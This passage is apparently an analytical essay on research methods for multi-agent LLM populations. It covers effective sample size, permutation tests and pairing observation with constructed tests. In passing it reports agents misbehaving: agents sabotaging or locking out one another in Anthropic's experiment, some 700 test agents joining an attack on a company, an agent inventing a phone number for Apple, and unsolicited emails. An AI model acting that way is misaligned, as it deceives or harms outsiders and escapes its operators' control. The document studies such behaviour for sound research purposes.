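Changes to the platform provide a different kind of evidence. When Moltbook edited its shared files, every agent received the new version. Influence between agents would normally take time to spread, so an abrupt change in behaviour right after an edit, such as Zerhoudi and colleagues observed for hard limits, points to the environment. But no agents kept the old file, so the effects of anything else that changed that day would look like effects of the edit.

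Moltbook could give the new file to a random half of its agents first, but those agents would affect the others. If the file told them to vote more, agents with the old file might see more votes and start voting more too, and the comparison would then understate the effect. It would be safer to give the file to whole communities chosen at random, preferably ones that share few members.

The outage that Li studied stopped agents from reading one another, but it also changed which agents were present, because agents returned only once their operators had reconnected them. This makes it hard to measure influence by comparing behavior before and after the outage. Any difference could come from the loss of contact or from the change in which agents were present.

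An experimenter can instead decide what each agent reads. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) ran 448 preregistered trials on a simulated social platform, using seven models, four topics and four random starting points. Agents that saw a feed of other agents' posts used more similar words, which is good evidence that the feed influenced their wording. Because the feed also ranked posts by votes, this comparison can't separate the effect of the posts from that of the ranking.

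In another comparison, Usman and Williamson showed agents hostile posts the same number of times, but attributed the posts to either one account or four. Four accounts did not reliably shift the other agents' opinions more than one did. Without this matching, agents facing four hostile accounts would probably also have seen more hostile posts, and we couldn't tell whether the number of posts or the number of accounts mattered.

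The most direct remedy is to run the same agents without contact. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) borrows its design from Music Lab, a 2006 experiment on how people choose songs. Agents take turns choosing items from a catalogue and recommending them. In the baseline, they choose independently, while in runs called influence worlds, each agent sees how many recommendations every item has received so far. The researchers run several influence worlds with the same model and items.

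If one item wins in the baseline and in every influence world, the model's preferences probably explain the win, although the counts may have increased its lead. If different items win in different influence worlds, early choices must have affected later ones, because the model's preferences were the same each time.

Repeated worlds can also separate the effects of a group's starting conditions from those of its history. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents in every world at first talked widely and then settled into a few lasting pairs. The study compares how often the same pairs recur across worlds with how often they would recur by chance. For example, there are 45 possible pairs among ten agents. If five lasting pairs form in each world, two unrelated worlds would have about 0.56 pairs in common on average. One shared pair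 would mean little, but four would suggest that something about those agents, such as their assigned personalities, draws them together.

### How much evidence eighty agents provide

Suppose an experimenter runs eight groups of ten agents and measures how honest each agent is. If the agents in a group don't influence one another, she has 80 independent observations. If each group develops its own norm and every member follows it exactly, she has only eight, because after testing one member she knows what the other nine will do.

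Most studies fall somewhere between these extremes. Let r be the within-run correlation, which is 0 if two agents from the same run are no more alike than two from different runs, and 1 if all the agents in a run are identical. With m runs of k agents, the variance of the overall average is

σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / (mk)

where σ² is the variance of a single agent's score. For n independent agents it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent agents that would provide the same precision:

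n = mk / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With eight runs of ten agents and r = 0.5, the effective size is 80/5.5, or about 14.5. Adding agents to each run hardly helps. Eight runs of 1,000 agents have an effective size of almost 16, and it cannot exceed m/r, which is 16 here, however many agents each run has. Doubling the number of runs to 16, still with ten agents each, raises the effective size from 14.5 to about 29.

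An experimenter with a budget for 80 agents could also use smaller groups. Twenty runs of four agents would count as 32 independent agents if r stayed at 0.5. But smaller groups might behave differently from larger ones, as they did in the convention experiments of Flint and colleagues, so her estimate would be more precise but would answer a slightly different question.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups. Li, Han and colleagues found that vocabularies grew further apart in 816 of 861 pairs of communities. But the pairs come from only 42 communities, so each community appears in 41 of them. If one community adopts unusual jargon, all 41 of its pairs move apart. The trend may well be real, but the pairs provide far fewer than 861 independent pieces of evidence for it.

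### One outcome per run

The formula applies to averages over individual agents, such as their average honesty. Other claims are about what happened to the whole population, such as whether it collapsed, formed a cartel or agreed on a convention. For these claims, each run provides only one observation, even if it includes 1,000 agents.

In the first Emergence World study, which reports one run for each model, all ten Grok agents died. Because the agents influence one another, these deaths count as one collapse rather than ten independent results. If only one in twenty such towns collapsed, a single run would have a 5% chance of showing a collapse, so this result is compatible with almost any collapse rate. Even if we generously treat this and the Grok collapse in the sequel as two runs of the same system, the same 5% threshold rules out only rates below about 22%.

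Comparing two models with one run each is harder still. Suppose towns collapse half the time whichever model they use. Then in half of these comparisons, one town will collapse and the other will survive, which could easily be mistaken for a difference between the models. Having more agents, days or logged actions doesn't solve this, because they don't show how much a second run with the same model would have differed.

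### Copies that talk and copies that write alone

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how interaction affects identical agents. Their test, SocCogEval, puts eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions on a committee that has to divide a budget. Half receive a private document that favours one set of priorities, and the other half receive a document that favours another. The agents then talk in pairs for 30 rounds, always with a partner that has the same document.

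Before and after, each agent answers a ten-question personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The drift score is the sum of the absolute changes in the five personality traits, and ranges from 0 to 20. The researchers repeated the test with two budgets, one for community grants and one for a company's adoption of AI. The table gives the average drift.

| What the agents did between questionnaires | Runs per budget | Community grants | AI adoption |
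|---|---|---|---|
| Read the document only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Read it, then wrote alone for 30 rounds | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Read it, then talked for 30 rounds | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Agents that talked drifted more than agents that only read the document, by 0.917 and 0.912, or about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0008 and 0.0039). Some drift occurs even without conversation because the model's answers are partly random. When the researchers repeated the questionnaires without that randomness, agents that had only read the document did not drift at all, and the differences rose to 1.227 and 1.094.

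Zheng and colleagues also had agents work alone, reasoning about the budget and then reconsidering and updating their views, with as many model calls as in the conversations. These agents' views shifted by 0.688 and 0.713 more than those of agents that only read the document, which is 75% and 78% of the shift with conversation. Conversation added 0.230 and 0.200, but neither increase was statistically significant (p = 0.14 and 0.39). The 95% intervals run from slightly below zero to about half of the total shift, so conversation may have contributed nothing or a substantial part.

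The paper says solo writing reproduced "part of" the shift, but on these figures it reproduced most of it. The main effect seems to come from working on a problem for 30 rounds and building up a long history, whether or not other agents are involved. The comparison is also imperfect because the two conditions match in the number of calls but not in the amount of text.

The title also makes a claim about independence, but a change in the average does not show that the agents depend on one another. If all 64 agents in the eight runs had written alone and drifted by the same amount, the average would have changed even though the agents were independent. To show dependence, the researchers need evidence that agents in the same run resemble one another more than they resemble agents in other runs.

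Zheng and colleagues also estimated this correlation. Among agents that talked to one another, it was −0.079 for the community grants and 0.034 for AI adoption. Among agents that only read the document and had no contact, it was 0.129 and 0.043. The correlation was no higher with interaction than without it. They warn that counting agents separately can overstate the sample size by a factor of up to 1.91, but this figure comes from a condition without interaction and is probably noise from having only five runs.

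The title's claim is therefore not established for the questionnaire, but the study has better evidence elsewhere. Every five rounds, the researchers asked agents about their views on the budget and compared how many words agents shared within each half of the committee and across the two halves. For the community grants, the gap between these measures grew from 0.059 to 0.087 among agents that talked, but went from 0.026 to 0.024 among the solitary writers. The other budget gave a similar result. Agents that talk evidently pick up one another's vocabulary, as Usman and Williamson found with a feed, although Zheng and colleagues treat this measure as descriptive.

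The size of the drift also depends on the model. In a later set of runs, drift rose during conversation by 1.645 and 1.289 in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but by 0.112 and 0.003 in GPT-4.1-mini. These runs had no solitary writers for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the DeepSeek increase is due to conversation.

The researchers are still right to treat the run as the unit of analysis, because they applied each condition to whole runs and agents that talk can affect one another even if one questionnaire fails to detect it. Estimates from eight runs are also too rough to rule out a modest correlation between agents in the same run. At r = 0.1, the 64 agents that talked would count as about 38 independent agents. Even a tiny correlation matters in larger populations. With 1,000 agents per run and r = 0.01, each run would count as about 91 independent agents.

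When every run has the same number of agents, analysing by run gives the same estimated effect as analysing by agent, and the researcher loses only some statistical power if the agents turn out to be independent. Treating dependent agents as independent is the more serious mistake, because it can make weak evidence look strong.

### What three runs against three can show

Zheng and colleagues calculated their main p-values with permutation tests, which show why the number of runs matters. Suppose a researcher has three runs with contact and three without. If contact makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary, and any three of the six runs could equally well have been labelled "with contact". There are 20 ways to assign the labels, and the p-value is the share of them that produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

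The strongest possible result is that all three runs with contact score higher than all three without. Of the 20 possible assignments, only one gives a difference that large in that direction, and swapping the two groups gives the same difference in the other direction. A two-sided test counts both, so p can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10. The result therefore can't meet the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the effect is and however many agents each run contains.

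| Runs in each condition | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 0.0008 |

Because the groups differ in size (eight runs against five), swapping their labels doesn't produce a second, equally extreme assignment, so p can be as low as 1/1,287. The community-grant comparison reached this minimum because every run with conversation had a higher average drift than every run without it. For AI adoption, one run with conversation tied with the highest run without it, and five of the 1,287 assignments gave a difference at least as large as the observed one.

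One of the paper's smaller checks shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Zheng and colleagues switched off the part of the harness that extracts memories from conversations, then compared three runs with conversation against three in which agents had neither a document nor a conversation. For the community grants, the averages were 2.000, 2.250 and 3.188 with conversation and 0.938, 0.688 and 0.688 without. Treating the 48 agents as independent gives a p-value of about 0.00000006, while treating the six runs as the units gives 0.10. They rely on the second figure and call the check exploratory. Every run with conversation averaged higher than every run without, so the 0.10 reflects the small number of runs rather than a weak effect.

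The paper also compares three runs with conversation against three without for each of five other models. None of these comparisons could have been significant alone. Averaged over the two budgets, all five showed more drift with conversation. If positive and negative results were equally likely, all five would be positive one time in 32, which gives the paper's one-sided p-value of 0.031. A two-sided test would give 0.0625. The DeepSeek comparison has a further problem that more runs can't fix. The recorded model names differ between its runs with conversation and those without, so the two conditions may have used different models.

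## Using observation and construction together

Records of a live population can show how often a situation arises in use, which a constructed test can't, but they seldom show what caused the agents' behaviour. Researchers can therefore combine the two methods. Those who watch a population notice a behaviour nobody had thought to test, and count how often it occurs. Others rebuild the situation, vary one factor at a time to find the cause, and try out a remedy. Once operators adopt the remedy, further observation shows whether the behaviour has become rarer.

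Suppose we want to know how often agents that share a codebase sabotage one another, and that they only do so when their instructions conflict. Then

P(sabotage) = P(conflict) × P(sabotage | conflict)

A constructed test builds conflicting instructions into every episode, so it measures only how often a conflict leads to sabotage. If instructions conflict in one job in 2,000 and 40% of conflicts lead to sabotage, the rate of sabotage in deployment would be one job in 5,000. A test result of 40% would then be consistent with a logged rate of one in 5,000.

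A test can also show whether a remedy works with far less data. Suppose a warning in the instructions cuts the rate in the test from 40% to 20%. An experimenter would have an 80% chance of detecting this drop with about 80 episodes with the warning and 80 without. In deployment, the same warning would lower the rate from 20 to 10 per 100,000 jobs. To have the same chance of detecting that drop, she would need about 235,000 jobs before the change and as many after it, even if every job were independent. But only the deployment data could show whether operators, reassured by the warning, began to put more agents on the same code. If that made conflicts twice as common, the overall rate would be no lower than before the warning.

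### Why the record can't wait

Developers usually test first and observe after release. This protects people from the failures that a test can reveal, and nobody quoted here wants to skip it. This order works best when the tested system stays the same, which agents rarely do. Rewording an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively means testing a different agent, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute. Populations change quickly too. Moltbook lost more than 90% of its weekly active agents after launch, and edited its shared files six times in 40 days.

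Suppose 30% of conflicts lead to sabotage in a March test, but only 6% do in September's deployment logs. The test may have been too harsh, or the models may have improved. If the experimenter also runs the test on September's model and gets 10%, she can separate the two explanations, because she then has test results and logs for the same model from the same period. The drop from 30% to 10% comes from the change of model, and the gap between 10% and 6% comes from differences between the test and deployment.

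Recording the observed population is more urgent than running constructed tests. An experimenter can test an old model a year later if the developer keeps it available, but nobody can record last spring's population now. So the argument for using both methods supports continuous recording more strongly than it supports running every study at the same time. Researchers can analyze the recordings later, when a test gives them a reason to.

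Researchers also need to observe their own tests, because agents they mean to test separately can become a population. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to test about 1,200 agents separately in July 2026, but the agents communicated with one another and some 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

### Who argues for what

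Nobody seems to have argued for applying the whole loop of observing, constructing and checking to groups of agents. The idea is an inference from several narrower proposals.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for proposals comes closest to combining observation and construction. The foundation asks for testbeds that are scalable, high-fidelity, externally valid, safe and secure, and reproducible. It would also fund rigorous ways of using records from deployed agents to design test environments and to check whether test results hold in deployment. The call does not cover measuring whether a remedy still works after release.

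Some of the criteria conflict. The foundation mentions a trade-off between scale and fidelity, and suggests that small models trained to imitate the strongest ones might stand in for them. Researchers would need to test these small models in groups as well as alone, because Flint and colleagues found that models with nearly identical individual tendencies can lead their groups to opposite conventions.

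Reid and colleagues argue that testing before deployment is not enough to give confident assurances, and propose introducing a system in four stages. An organisation starts with simplified simulations, moves to realistic but isolated tests, then runs a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally deploys the system with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm than the last if something goes wrong. When the results of two stages disagree, the organisation should find out why before going further.

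This approach does the work in sequence and assumes that one organisation controls all the agents and can therefore read every log and postpone the next stage. Nobody has that power on an open forum or in a market. Reid and colleagues also warn that the extra oversight in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once people reduce that oversight.

The guide suggests a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and deployment. If a failure occurs at rate p in simulation, the organisation should plan for a rate of p × n, where n is the safety factor. With p = 2% and n = 5, it would plan for 10%. The factor should be larger for complex settings than for simple, well-validated ones, but the guide gives no way to calculate it. An organisation could estimate it from deployment records. If the failure in this example occurred 6% of the time in deployment, the right factor for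 that system was 3, which is a sensible starting point for the next similar system.

Multiplying a simulated failure rate by a factor doesn't help if the failure never occurred in simulation, because the result is always zero. Yet 60 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 5%. Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by deliberately stressing the system, for example with a malfunctioning agent, instead of repeating normal runs.

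Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for complementing benchmarks with long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers assess by closely reading a few runs. These evaluations have five typical features, though no single one is decisive: the setting is live, each task would take a person days or weeks, there are few tasks, people may help with incidental obstacles, and researchers rely more on logs than on scores.

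The proposal concerns groups only incidentally. In Kapoor and colleagues' own experiment, one agent developed a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. Several of the ten earlier projects they describe used groups, including the AI Village and an attempt by the software company Cursor to build a web browser with hundreds of agents. Without a hierarchy, only two or three of Cursor's agents did effective work. When Kapoor and colleagues list the limits of their method, they don't discuss how agents affect one another, even though the Cursor finding is about a group.

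Their aim also differs, because they want to know the most an agent can do. A single success is informative for that purpose, but it is weak evidence of how often groups misbehave. They also told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that completing a task shows an agent can do it, whether or not it knew about the test. They acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't extend to tests of whether agents behave well.

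Some alignment researchers want constructed experiments large enough to approximate a society of agents. They argue that the future depends both on what agents are like and on what happens when many of them interact, and that research has focused on the first. Large experiments could compare forms of governance, audits or negotiation procedures before anyone adopts them, and might reveal effects that theory and small tests would miss. But a budget for 10,000 agents buys only ten runs of 1,000, and so only ten observations of whether an outcome such as a collapse occurs.

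Work on simulated human platforms divides the work in a similar way. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) presents simulation as a way to sharpen hypotheses, which field experiments, laboratory studies or observation can then settle.

### A loop that stops halfway

The best example of an observation leading to a constructed test is Anthropic's experiment with three programming agents that received incompatible instructions. Anthropic says a behaviour it had seen in deployment inspired the experiment.

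| Step | What it requires | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | How often deployed agents get conflicting instructions, and how often they clash | That it saw such behaviour, without a rate |
| Construct | A repeatable version of the situation | 120 episodes for each model |
| Find the cause | Runs that differ in one factor | Comparisons between models |
| Try a remedy | Runs with and without it | No test of a remedy for this behaviour |
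| Predict | A rate for deployment, stated in advance | No rate, only a general expectation that agents in the wild will vary more |
| Check | The rate in deployment before and after the remedy | Nothing |

Anthropic has therefore published the constructed test, but little about the clash that came before it or what came after. It describes the test as "inspired by" the original clash, so it is also unclear how closely the two match. In the test, all three agents ran on the same model and had enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. Deployed agents may have fewer permissions, and Anthropic expects that they won't all be Claude.

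An experimenter could vary these features next by telling the agents about one another at the start, taking away their power to lock accounts, or mixing models. If an early warning prevented most clashes, she could combine that result with a count of conflicts in deployment to predict how much the warning would reduce them. In the earlier example, she would predict a fall from 20 to 10 conflicts per 100,000 jobs. If the rate stayed near 20, either the remedy or the estimate would be wrong.

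Simply comparing the months before and after the warning could still be misleading. In the experiment, some newer models settled far more of their conflicts by truce than older ones did. If Anthropic released such a model in the same month as the warning, clashes might become rarer even if the warning had no effect. Giving the warning to a random half of the codebases first would avoid this problem.

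Anthropic ends its post by saying that people will discover what makes these interactions go well either "deliberately and early" or, by default, in production. It prefers the first, which is a reasonable goal, but this experiment exists because somebody noticed a problem in production. Early testing and observation in production therefore seem less like alternatives than the post suggests.

### Objections to doing both

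Live experiments can be expensive. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of the AI Village at about $50,000 a year. Binksmith's figure is higher, at $10,000 a month, perhaps because the Village has grown. An Anthropic project in which agents wrote a compiler cost about $20,000. But much of the expense is sometimes avoidable. The app experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had approved it.

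The work of reading the results may be harder to reduce. Logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. A hundred million tokens are roughly 75 million words, which would take a person about 5,000 hours to read. Researchers therefore have to delegate most of the reading to LLMs, which miss things and make things up. Reid and colleagues advise checking an LLM's labels against those of human readers on a representative sample, and repeating the check whenever the agents, their tasks or the labeling LLM change. This means continuous analysis takes a lot of work, though storing the logs and reading a random sample takes much less.

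Live agents can also harm people who never agreed to take part. The Village's agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. The agent in the app experiment gave Apple an invented phone number, and the researchers discovered this only when they reviewed the logs. They recommend using a second agent to monitor the first in real time. They also kept their practice runs out of Apple's review queue and told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them.

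This objection applies to researchers who release agents, but much less to those who study an existing population. Observers who see agents defrauding someone, however, have to choose between intervening, which changes the population they are studying, and letting the fraud continue to avoid influencing their data. They should probably set a threshold for intervening before the study begins, and report each time they intervene.

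The most useful logs are often private because they may contain an operator's emails, a customer's address or a company's code. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to publish full logs so that others can check the analysis. Researchers can feasibly do this for agents they run themselves, but not for a customer's agent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) look for a way to connect private evidence from deployment with public evaluation. They note that hand-written test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests, and propose supplementing them with real chats.

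That work covers chats rather than groups, where consent is harder to get. If a conversation involves agents from five operators, and each operator independently agrees to share the log with probability 0.8, all five will agree only about a third of the time. With two operators, both will agree 64% of the time, so the shared data would overrepresent small groups. A developer could instead publish counts, such as conflicts per 100,000 jobs, without transcripts. Outsiders would have to trust those counts unless an auditor could see the logs.

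Results from live settings are also hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues accept that their evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of one agent may differ more than two agents do. The internet changes too, so an agent that repeats a task a year later may find help online that did not exist before. To compare how often a behaviour occurs before and after deployment, it may be enough to define and count the behaviour the same way in the test logs and the deployment logs.

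Constructed tests aren't automatically comparable either. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) describes a joint evaluation with its Korean counterpart that tested whether agents handle sensitive data reliably. The institutes agreed on the main features of the harness and on the scoring criteria, but each built its own environment to see whether this affected the findings. More projects should copy this design, because if two teams' versions of a test differ as much from each other as either does from deployment, the gap between test and deployment isn't evidence of anything specific to deployment.

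### Would better tests be enough?

A more basic objection is that researchers could make constructed tests more realistic and leave live populations alone. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum modelled on a real one. Researchers could use it for what-if experiments, such as adding AI agents to a forum of simulated people and tracking how toxic or repetitive the discussion becomes. These experiments can be repeated and can't hurt anyone outside the simulation.

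But the forum's agents have no long-term memory. This makes short-term effects easier to interpret and rules out slow effects, such as feuds, which persistent worlds are well suited to studying. According to the study, training models to please people may also suppress disagreement and make a simulated conflict too friendly.

Reid and colleagues point out that a more complex simulation may look more like real systems in general but be harder to match to any particular one. A designer who adds memory, money and reputation has to decide how much of each to include, and without records from the real system she can only guess. More realistic tests therefore depend on observation too. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that, past some point, using the real setting may even take less work than building an elaborate imitation.

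Another proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, recommends studying specific properties of agents instead of using realistic scenarios. Some of these properties appear only in relation to other agents. The paper argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* likewise argues that cooperation in simple games isn't enough reason to expect cooperation in real situations.

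Studying properties is attractive because a property such as a tendency to retaliate might matter in markets, codebases and forums alike. If so, a researcher who measured it once could make predictions about all three. She would still have to check in real populations whether the property carries over. A tendency to retaliate is also visible only when somebody provokes the agent, so she would need to observe how often that happens and what form the provocation takes. Studying properties therefore changes what researchers construct, but they still need to observe real populations.

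### Three designs that combine them

A researcher can turn the Moltbook archive into a test by taking a real conversation, cutting it off before one agent's reply, and asking a new model to continue. Agents actually met the situation, and she can repeat it with as many models as she likes. If she draws the conversations at random, the results also reflect how common each kind of situation was.

The replay works for only one step. Once the new model says something different from the original agent, the remaining messages in the archive are no longer replies to what it said. The archive also lacks the original agent's private instructions, so the researcher has to make them up. And a public archive may end up in a model's training data, so the model could recall the original reply.

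Opening a controlled world to outside agents, as Cognizant has done with TerraLingua, lets the other agents react. The designers keep full records and can limit damage by cutting the world off from the internet. They could also run several copies of the world, change one rule in half of them, and assign arriving operators to copies at random. All of an operator's agents should go to the same copy, or the operator could carry information between copies. With one outcome per copy, the researchers would need at least eight copies for a statistically significant result. If few people volunteer agents, each copy might be nearly empty. Volunteers may also choose different models and goals from people who deploy agents for work.

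The most direct evidence would come from a randomized experiment on a live platform. The platform's owner could introduce a new rule in randomly chosen communities, ideally ones that share few members, and compare them with the rest. The experiment would need the owner's agreement, and because the agents, tasks and operators would be real, any harm would be too.

| Design | Who takes part | What researchers can vary | Do the other agents react? | Risk to outsiders |
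|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed archive | Agents from a past population, with one replaced | The new agent's model and instructions | No | Mainly to privacy |
| Controlled world open to outsiders | Agents whose operators volunteer | The rules and the environment | Yes | Low if the world is cut off from the internet |
| Random change on a live platform | The agents already there | One rule, file or message at a time | Yes | Highest, because agents can affect real people and property |

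For clashes like those Anthropic saw, a replay would be an easy first check. A researcher could show a new model the log up to the point where an agent discovers that someone has overwritten its work, and record what the model does next. Measuring a remedy's effect on the actual rate of clashes would require the live design. Anthropic makes Claude Code, the harness used in its experiment, so it could add a notice about other agents in a random half of the codebases where several agents work. At 20 clashes per 100,000 jobs, each half would again need about 235,000 jobs to detect a halving of the rate, and more if the same few codebases produced most of the clashes.
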